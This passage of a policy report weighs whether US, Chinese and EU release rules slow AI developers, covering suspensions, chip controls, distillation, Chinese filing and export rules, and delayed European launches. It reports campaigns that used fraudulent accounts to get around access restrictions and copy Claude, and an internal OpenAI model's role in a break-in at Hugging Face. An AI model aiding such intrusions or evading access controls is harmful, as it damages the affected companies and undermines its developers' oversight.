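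| Length | Share of a 4-month lead, full day lost | Share of an 8-month lead, full day lost | Share of a 4-month lead, tenth of a day lost | Share of an 8-month lead, tenth of a day lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 11% | 5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 19 days | 16% | 8% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 30 days | 25% | 12% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 90 days | 74% | 37% | 7.4% | 3.7% |

The June suspension can't explain K3, even if each day offline cut the American lead by a full day. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, and cutting an eight-month lead to four would take about 120. The suspension also applied to only one American company, while the lead depends on whichever American company is ahead.

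None of the four measures required companies to stop research, so losing a full day of research for each day a measure lasts is a worst case. If each day instead set research back by a tenth of a day, it would take 64 suspensions like June's to erase a four-month American lead. Of the four measures, only the 90-day review could threaten that lead, and only if research stopped during the review.

The table also leaves out any time that Chinese developers lose when they cannot distil a withheld model. If, for example, the suspension set Anthropic back by 1.9 days and Moonshot by three, Anthropic's lead would have grown by about a day.

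### Where Chinese progress comes from

American officials say that much of it comes from distillation. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the method is attractive because developers need large amounts of good training data, and a strong model can produce it automatically. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

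In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency went further, naming six Chinese companies and writing that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that data from distillation went into K3.

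The number of exchanges shows that someone tried hard to copy Claude, but not how much the copying helped. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges returned 2,000 tokens, the company collected about 7 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in a large model's initial training. Seven billion tokens would matter mostly in the later stages, when a developer teaches a model to reason and work through tasks. Mowshowitz thought K3 was closest to the American models in those stages and called it "somewhat distilled".

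Taboga gives a reason why copying should work worse on long tasks. A model trained on another's answers learns from situations its teacher got into. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation the teacher never showed it. If it departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

With an error rate ε of 1 percent per step, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 percent over ten steps and 63 percent over a hundred. A model that learns by trial and error has practised recovering from its mistakes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does so much worse on long attacks than on general rankings. That is plausible, but a shortage of chips could also explain the difference, because trial-and-error training takes a great deal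 of computing power. Chinese labs can also combine the two methods by training a model on copied answers first and then letting it practise.

American companies can make distillation harder without withholding a model. They already hide or summarise their models' reasoning, the output most useful to an imitator, and block accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk.

K3's training probably drew little on Fable 5, which had been on public sale for only about 18 days before K3 came out. Older models such as Opus 4.6 had been available for months and are more likely sources. If so, a restriction affects the next generation of Chinese models more than the current one. A restriction of a few weeks also does little to stop copying unless it becomes permanent, because imitators can start when sales resume.

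Chinese labs also do original research. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot says K3's design makes training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2, released in July 2025. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised components, called experts, at a time, so each answer takes far less computation than the model's total size suggests. Osmonbekov quotes Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum, who credits Chinese labs with a tenfold cut in the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others. Distillation can't account for advances like these, because a model's answers don't reveal how to build it more efficiently.

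### Whether chip controls have slowed Chinese labs

American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, though the US government approved sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, in late 2025. If the controls work, they slow China far more than delaying a release slows the United States. Chinese executives at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 called the controls a major obstacle. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that the executives described American computing infrastructure as ten to a hundred times larger than China's. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

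These executives had a motive to complain. One analyst told Semafor that they might be lobbying Beijing for permission to buy Nvidia chips (*Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening*, 2026). Their companies' behaviour is better evidence of a chip shortage. Moonshot turned away paying customers in July, and DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most of its customers, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. A shortage this severe has probably also reduced the number of experiments they run.

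Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's shortage of computing power to scarce capital, especially at start-ups, as well as to export controls. Moonshot's annualized revenue was only about $300 million in June. Without the controls, it could have bought better chips, but not necessarily many more of them.

Anthropic is one of the best-known supporters of tight controls. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models* summarises a policy paper that argues for them with two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens the controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, which gain a commanding lead and set the rules for the technology. In the other, it does not act, and Chinese labs catch up or move ahead. The paper treats computing power as America's main advantage and distillation as a way around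 it, so blocking only distillation or only China's access to computing power would leave the lead vulnerable. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back its competitors.

The best reply is that a shortage of computing power made Chinese labs more efficient. Burke argues that it led them to find cheaper methods, while American labs at first relied on having more computing power. Chinese developers also turned to domestic chips such as Huawei's, and this could eventually make the controls useless. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the price of American models.

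That shows how Chinese labs adapted, but a lab can adapt to a shortage and still be slower than it would have been with enough chips. On Alexander's scale, ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, so a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency would be worth about five to ten months. But Moonshot measured that gain against its own model from a year earlier, and American labs also became more efficient during that year. American labs can also read Moonshot's technical report and use the same methods on many more chips.

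The export controls have probably slowed Chinese labs, though nobody can say by how many months. The lag is poor evidence of this, since it would look the same if the constraint were money or experience. Smuggling also makes the lag harder to interpret. CFR reports that American officials believe DeepSeek trained V4 on banned Nvidia chips. If they are right, the eight-month lag arose while the controls were being evaded.

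### How investors reacted

Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared how financial markets moved around K3's release with how they reacted to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. R1 was the first Chinese model to alarm American investors. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model, and it reported spending only about $5.6 million to train the model R1 was built on. K3's developer made no such claim about cost.

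Taboga calculated how much each price changed between the closes on the first and last days of a short window. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so Taboga used futures that cryptocurrency exchanges offered on their expected share prices.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
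| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI futures | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | – | −1.8% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In 2025 investors sold shares in chipmakers, apparently because they thought AI might need fewer chips. In 2026 the largest falls were in the shares of two other Chinese labs. Taboga reads K3 as news that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at near-frontier prices, which hurt small labs with little else to sell. American companies and large Chinese ones such as Alibaba could rely on established customers, software and data centres. Alibaba's shares fell only 0.7 percent.

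The study does not isolate the effect of either release. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and in July investors were also reassessing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Taboga did not adjust the returns for any of this. The January window also covers only one trading day's change, because it spanned a weekend, while the July window covers two. Because the futures are thinly traded, a fall of 1.8 percent is weak evidence about Anthropic, though Zhipu's 35 percent fall is harder to dismiss as noise.

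On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, the share of tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 to 23 percent between January and July 2026. Their weekly volume still almost tripled, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, because the whole market grew so fast. OpenRouter attracts customers who switch easily, while most big companies buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. An American company that has to delay a release now risks losing customers like OpenRouter's to Chinese developers as well as to American competitors.

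## China's controls on its own models

David Sacks's warning that "an FDA for AI" could make America lose the race is convincing only if government controls delay Chinese developers less than American ones. Since August 2023, China has required a government assessment before chatbots and similar services are released to the Chinese public. That requirement began almost three years before President Trump signed his order on voluntary review. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed a second set of controls, on sending AI technology abroad.

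### How a Chinese developer gets a model to market

The main requirement of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services is in Article 17, as Hogue-Spears explains in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before it opens to the public. This presumably covers nearly all general-purpose chatbots, since they can discuss politics with millions of people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the assessment.

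A national standards committee told developers not to use any training source in which more than 5 percent of the information is illegal or harmful, CoinGeek reported. Harmful information includes anything that undermines national unity or goes against socialist ideals. CAC teams also audit models' answers, looking mainly for a high rate of acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions, according to a July 2025 history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The audits do not focus on hacking ability, and Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing would need new standards before it could use the assessment to look for dangerous capabilities.

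The rules apply to services offered to the public and exclude research and internal tools. A developer can therefore keep training models and use its newest one in its own research while the CAC examines the public product.

On a plain reading, a developer can publish an open-weight model without the CAC's approval, because publishing weights is not in itself a service to the Chinese public. The developer, or any other company, does need approval to run a public chatbot on those weights for Chinese users.

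The best-documented case is Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, which opened to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect. Hogue-Spears argues that published requirements speed up deployment for firms that prepare. But according to Carnegie's history, Baidu had released an invitation-only version a month before the CAC published draft rules in April 2023, so the public waited about five months longer than the first outside users. The final rules did not exist for most of that time, and Baidu may have needed some of it to improve the product. The 16 days and the five months are low and high estimates of the delay caused by the rules, for one large company in the system's first weeks.

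Later figures give the number of services that completed the process, but not how long they waited or how many failed. Developers completed filings for 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Carnegie's history describes the CAC as approving filings at an accelerating rate. The rate did rise, but by less than the annual totals suggest, because the rules were in force for only four and a half months of 2023. The monthly average went from about 14 to about 20. Hogue-Spears gives a total of 346 by April 2025, which implies 11 to 15 a month in early 2025. Slower approvals or a shortage of new products could explain that fall.

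### Looser when behind, tighter when confident

Carnegie's history argues that Chinese leaders loosen their rules when they think the country is behind in technology and reassert control when they feel strong. It divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | How China saw its position | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident, with a strong economy | A crackdown on technology companies; the first algorithm rules |
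| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softer rules on generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek R1, with a weak economy | Signs of tighter control, and a campaign to spread AI through industry |

In the years before ChatGPT, a confident China wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Carnegie Endowment study (2023) counts both among the country's three most concrete and influential AI regulations. The algorithm rules created the registration system that the Cyberspace Administration of China later adapted for chatbots.

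The drafting of the Interim Measures is the best evidence for the cycle. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars published objections, and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of the suggested changes. China also put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law. The title of an analysis by the leading legal scholar Zhang Linghan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," reflected the prevailing view.

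Chinese authorities tightened controls again after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, this time on people and money. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. The government also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures could affect development more directly than the filing requirement for finished chatbots, because they limit whom researchers can meet and where a company can raise money. But they may also help DeepSeek keep its best staff, so their net effect on its speed is unclear.

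Four periods are limited evidence of a cycle, and choosing their boundaries in hindsight can make the pattern look neater. According to Carnegie's history, confidence and economic growth always moved together before 2025, which makes it hard to tell which of them drove policy. But the first period, as the history describes it, looks like an exception, because the economy was growing by about 6.5 percent a year while China thought it was behind in AI. The rules were light in that period, so if this reading is right, technological position mattered more than growth.

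Events since then mostly fit this account. China's economy was weak in 2025, yet the government kept issuing new rules. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes trial measures from April 2026 on the ethics review of AI research, which rely mainly on institutions reviewing themselves. In July 2026 China introduced three more sets of rules or guidance, on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees them as a move from broad principles to detailed operational requirements. China still has no general AI law. The national legislature included one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

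### The July 2026 talks on foreign access

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions the report, and Hogue-Spears says the Ministry of Commerce met the companies. The talks were exploratory, and the authorities had not yet published a proposal.

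In *谭谈："中国AI禁令"是怎么回事*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that officials began work on the October draft in the first half of 2026, before Kimi K3 came out in July. It adds that agencies consulted leading companies during that work. The July meetings may have been part of that consultation rather than a response to China's new strength.

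AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of American models like Mythos also worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own. Competitors could learn what was possible from the announcement of Mythos Preview, without access to the model.

A ban on foreign access would have deprived Chinese companies of customers abroad, which is one reason to expect them to resist it. It would also have made the American lead look larger than it was, because outside testers could not have used China's best models.

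### The October draft

On 16 October China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export the country bans or restricts. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). Exporters could not send banned technologies abroad and would need a licence for restricted ones.

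The criteria for AI fall into several groups:

- **Training data.** The draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as core national data, and restrict those trained on merely important data, whatever their size.
- **Use.** Agents above a certain level of performance would be restricted, and agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would be banned.
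- **Hacking.** The ministry lists AI that generates and mutates malicious code among the banned technologies, and AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities among the restricted ones.
- **Scale and ability.** Yuyuan Tantian mentions thresholds of 10²⁶ operations of computing, 2 trillion parameters and a place among the ten most capable in the world.

Under a top-ten threshold, whether a model is controlled depends on how it ranks against its competitors. The threshold would cover few Chinese models if China fell behind and more if it caught up. Unlike a fixed score threshold, it would stop applying to a model once ten better ones existed.

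Kimi K3 is above the parameter limit, but its weights are already public, and the draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The business outlet Caixin reports in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that future open-source releases would get automatic licences.

The ministry's spokesperson explained the other exemptions in answers published by CCTV News. The deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

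| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app, programming interface (API) or online software | Outside the controls |
| Small version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence needed |

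The spokesperson said automatic licensing would basically let companies export as soon as they reported. It would also cover chip manufacturing abroad, work on international standards, and joint research that uses foreign resources.

The draft is far milder on online access than the idea officials discussed in July. An American company could use a top Chinese model through an API without an export licence. The draft also gives developers a small reason to keep models closed, because publishing weights requires an automatic licence while selling access requires none. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private in November, but it had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

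The ministry presented the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. It said some listed technologies could help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure. The solar entries suggest that China also wants to protect a technological lead. When China added battery-making technologies to the same catalogue in July 2025, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) took this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, cites analysts who say China now exports technology as well as importing it, and has to prevent core technologies from leaking out. Export controls can protect a lead only if a country has one, so the draft fits Carnegie's cycle.

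Interim registration began the day the ministries published the draft. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. The requirement covers sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad and changes that put a technology's owner under foreign control. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and registration continues until the revised catalogue takes effect. Registration is much less harsh than the order China's state planner gave Meta in April to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of the agent start-up Manus.

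Announcement No. 48 sets no waiting period, and the first registrations went quickly. By 22 October, six days after the rule took effect, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to the account Yuyuan Tantian. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that companies could continue commercialization "as usual". The account has close ties to the government and was answering fears of an export ban, so it had good reason to pick cases that went smoothly. DeepSeek published its internal software for running models on 20 October, according to a headline linked from 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). If DeepSeek had registered only that software, its quick registration would be weak evidence of how long a new frontier model would take.

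The change also mattered less to foreign users than news of an approval suggested. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese labs

Chinese rules clearly caused few of the known release delays. In mid-2025, Carnegie's history suggested that DeepSeek's planned R2 model might be late, but attributed the possible delay to a shortage of advanced chips. The clearest interruption affected a consumer feature. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* reports that some major platforms suspended human-like role-play agents while they reviewed new compliance requirements. The platforms may lose users, but the suspension probably has little effect on research into the next model.

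Chinese labs also kept releasing models. Z.ai alone released three between June and November, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max a few weeks after interim registration began. These releases make a growing backlog unlikely, but they don't rule out a fixed delay to each model, which would leave the gaps between releases unchanged.

A better test would compare the dates when a model becomes available on a foreign website, as downloadable weights, and in an app for the Chinese public. If the CAC's assessment causes long delays, the domestic app should regularly come last. Moonshot released K3 in the opposite order, offering it through its own website and API eleven days before publishing the weights, but one launch is weak evidence.

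Chinese executives' public complaints, like those at the Beijing conference in January, have been about chips. Their silence about the CAC would be only weak evidence that it causes no trouble, because criticising Beijing is much riskier for them than criticising Washington.

Some scholars think that Chinese regulation has helped the industry. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the rules offer the public little protection and work largely by signaling the government's intentions to companies and helping to coordinate their efforts. This signaling could speed up investment, but it is harder to see how it would make up for the data and staff time a developer spends on political content. The 5 percent limit on harmful material affects training itself, so it could reduce a model's quality even if the assessment took no time.

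Suppose again that a tenth of a lab's progress depends on its newest model being publicly available, which is an invented figure. Baidu's 16-day wait would then delay the next model by 1.6 days, and its five-month wait would delay it by about 15 days. We can't tell which is closer to the typical delay without knowing how long filing usually takes for recent models.

### Do only American labs face a speed limit?

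China requires an assessment before a public launch, while the American order leaves review voluntary, at least on paper, so the claim is wrong about releases. As for development, neither government limits training, and American chip policy restrains Chinese labs more than China's release rules appear to.

| Stage | American closed-model lab | Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Outside the June order | Outside the Interim Measures, but short of advanced chips |
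| Public release at home | Voluntary review of up to 30 days for models with strong hacking ability | Mandatory assessment and filing for public chatbots |
| Online access from abroad | Usually open, but export controls suspended two models in June | Outside the October draft |

The CAC mainly checks political content, so a developer that has learned to pass its review may not face a longer wait when its next model is better at hacking. The American review exists for such models. As capabilities grow, American labs could therefore lose more time to review, while Chinese labs lose about as much as before.

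Kimi K3 does not show this happening, because its weaker hacking skills might have kept it below an American-style threshold. GLM-5.3 came closer, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, about as long as the GPT-5.6 preview lasted.

A Chinese model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos would be a harder case. Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to test it with government agencies and trusted institutions first, then allow monitored access through an API, and later release a reduced version to consumers. That would be much like what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. It is unclear how the October draft would treat such a model if its weights were open, because the draft promises automatic licences for open-source AI but bans exports of technology for generating malicious code, and the model could fall under both rules.

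## Late and missing releases in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The United States and China restricted models built by their own companies, but regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom deal mostly with American companies, which can launch a product at home and release it in Europe later or not at all. This has happened often enough for researchers to count the cases and look for causes.

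### GovAI's count of 375 releases

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They counted a release as late or missing if it reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all. They used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each delay or absence.

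| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delays to the model ranked best at the time | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |
| Public models delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

GovAI assessed the causes of 68 cases and attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes. A model that came late to both markets seems to count as two cases, because 11 percent of the 375 releases (about 41) and 7 percent (about 26) add up to roughly 68.

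The percentages give a minor update the same weight as a flagship model, and a short delay the same weight as no release at all. GovAI therefore also checked how long Europeans waited for whichever model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. British users never had to wait, but EU users waited 71 days in 2024 for the Claude 3 Opus web app. European developers could use the model through its API as soon as Americans could.

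The causes are less certain than the dates. Companies don't always explain a late release, and a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to blame it. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says that regulation was not necessarily the only cause in the 56 cases. For instance, a developer short of chips might launch in its largest market first and mention only the legal obstacles elsewhere.

Delays became less common over time. GovAI suggests that AI companies turned from research organisations into businesses, with compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere. Regulators also clarified how data protection law applies to language models. If this clarification was the main reason for the decline, many of the earlier delays came from uncertainty about the law, which faded without the law changing.

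GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than European regulation does. Anthropic and OpenAI offered Mythos Preview and the specialised models GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT Rosalind only to selected users, and in June 2026 the US directive against Anthropic cut off Europeans along with everyone else.

### Why data protection caused most of the delays

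The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it about identifiable people. GovAI found that training on such data was the main legal difficulty, and that images, audio and live video seemed to face greater barriers than text.

OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, launched in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK the following January. Fortune (2025) listed it that month alongside late European launches of Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. Several of these are applications or features, so a count of language models probably misses some of the products Europeans waited for.

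Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, yet it had fewer delays. Judith Arnal, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, attributes the difference to the way the EU implements the regulation, and cites Meta's plan to train a model on its users' public posts. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that can allow a company to use data without consent. The British authorities quickly accepted that basis, while the board that coordinates national regulators in the EU took months to issue an opinion. GovAI also points to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification in the EU.

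The comparison with Britain is good evidence that the text of the law doesn't explain the whole delay. But it doesn't prove that regulators caused the rest, because the two markets differ in other ways. For example, a model that works well only in English is ready for Britain before it is ready for most of the EU, and GovAI lists missing language support among the non-regulatory causes of delay.

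Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reported in July that the European Parliament was examining a proposal to make the EU's data rules easier for AI developers to follow. However, she added that a review of copyright rules could make advanced models harder to get.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT, which had already been released. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The ban lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

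David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used the ban as a natural experiment on programmers. They took public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and compared Italian users with users in neighbouring countries:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Subtracting the change in the other countries removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. This is valid only if Italian output would otherwise have changed in the same way as output in the other countries.

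Kreitmeir and Raschky's first draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days of the ban. That figure covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation, and measures only whether they published a finished version of a program. They normally did so on about 2.4 percent of days, and the ban lowered the chance by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, nor did the output of users without an affiliation. The effect had gone by the third business day.

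*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the draft and reached a different conclusion. It covers more than 36,000 users, up from about 8,000, and adds Spain to the comparison countries, Austria and France. It compares the four working days before the ban with the four after it. The main outcomes are whether a user produced any output on a given day and whether the user closed an "issue", a note about a bug or an unfinished task.

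| GitHub users | Usual chance of output | Change after the ban | Usual chance of closing an issue | Change after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 points, not significant | 1.4% | −0.45 points |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 points | 0.9% | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 points, not significant | 2.0% | −0.8 points |

Overall output hardly changed. Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise. They cite a test in which it answered 52 percent of programming questions incorrectly and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time.

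The drop in closed issues depends largely on an adjustment for differing trends between Italy and the other countries. When Kreitmeir and Raschky leave out this adjustment, the drop for all users almost disappears, and overall output rises significantly. Among experienced users, the drop shrinks by about half. Four working days without ChatGPT seem to have done little measurable harm to Italian programmers as a group.

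They could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology. Many people also got around the ban. Google's index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, runs from 0 to 100. On the first working day, it was 52 points higher than the first draft's model predicted without a ban, and over the week it averaged about 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by roughly 10 percent. Many employers prohibit these tools on work computers, so the workarounds probably helped people at home more than people in offices.

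The study is a poor guide to the effect a similar ban would have now. In early 2023, most people used ChatGPT by asking questions in a chat window and copying the answers, whereas coding agents now do long stretches of the work themselves. The study also measures the output of OpenAI's customers, not the pace of OpenAI's own development. Losing one country for four weeks is unlikely to have delayed OpenAI's next model much.

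### Whether late European releases slowed developers

GovAI's data show when a market got a model, but the developers trained most of these models in the United States and could continue there while Europeans waited. A late European launch costs them some sales and feedback from one region. The formula from the first section can include this by adding m, the region's share of what the developer gains from having its newest model in public hands:

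delay = s × m × R

If a tenth of a developer's progress depends on public release (s = 0.1) and the EU supplies a fifth of that benefit (m = 0.2), a 71-day wait would delay the next model by 1.4 days. Both fractions are invented. The actual delay for Claude 3 Opus would be shorter, because Anthropic was already selling API access to European developers.

Regulation could also delay development in a way that GovAI's method would miss. If a company holds back a model everywhere until it meets European requirements, Americans and Europeans get it on the same day and the measured delay is zero. Some of the decline in delays might have happened because companies learned to finish the legal work before launching anywhere. Comparing release dates between countries cannot distinguish this from a real fall in the regulatory burden.

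Data protection law also affects training, because a developer may have to leave out some Europeans' posts or pictures. This could make a model slightly worse at European languages and subjects, but it would hardly change the pace of frontier development unless the missing data were unusually valuable.

### The AI Act since August 2026

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but its data could hardly have provided much. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they applied during only ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the data end. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the researchers' caution on this point.

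The Act applies earlier in a model's life than American review or China's assessment of chatbots. According to the European Commission, a company that learns it is developing one of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. Most of the relevant companies had signed a code of practice on how to do this, and the Commission's AI Office spent the first year talking with them about compliance.

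Since August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks, as the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

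Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that, by 28 August, the AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. The Act requires a public summary of the material used to train each model. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin research group AIAL, found 39 summaries and judged that about 20 models still lacked one. If that preliminary count is right, several developers chose to offer a model without the required summary rather than withdraw it.

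OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after enforcement began and 56 days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. The previous gap between releases was 77 days, so there is no sign that the Act slowed OpenAI. However, OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-6 Astra before August. A better test would repeat GovAI's count for models that companies began developing after enforcement started.

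The Act would matter more for development if it also covered internal use. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. She starts from the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, a research model available only inside the company played the largest confirmed role in it. If her reading is right, the EU has a legal claim to oversee the stage at which AI speeds up research on the next model. Enforcing that claim would be hard when the model, the chips and the staff are all in California.

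### Governments without leading labs

The EU and the UK have some AI developers, including Mistral in France and the American-owned Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but most frontier companies are beyond their direct control. The US government can order an American developer to keep a model from its own foreign staff, and Chinese authorities can screen a developer's investors. European regulators mainly control the terms on which foreign companies may sell in Europe.

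The usual argument that delay gives up a lead in the AI race therefore applies less to the EU, which does not lead in developing frontier models. The EU does risk falling behind in using AI, because its businesses and hospitals wait for models that competitors elsewhere are already adopting.

Whether a local restriction is worth that wait depends on where the harm would occur. An Italian regulator can protect Italians from misuse of their personal data by making the company change its practices. But keeping a model out of Europe may do little to prevent cyberattacks, because an attacker elsewhere can still use it against a European hospital, and the hospital might be less able to defend itself without it. For dangers like this, a government without leading labs usually needs access to the model more than the power to block it.

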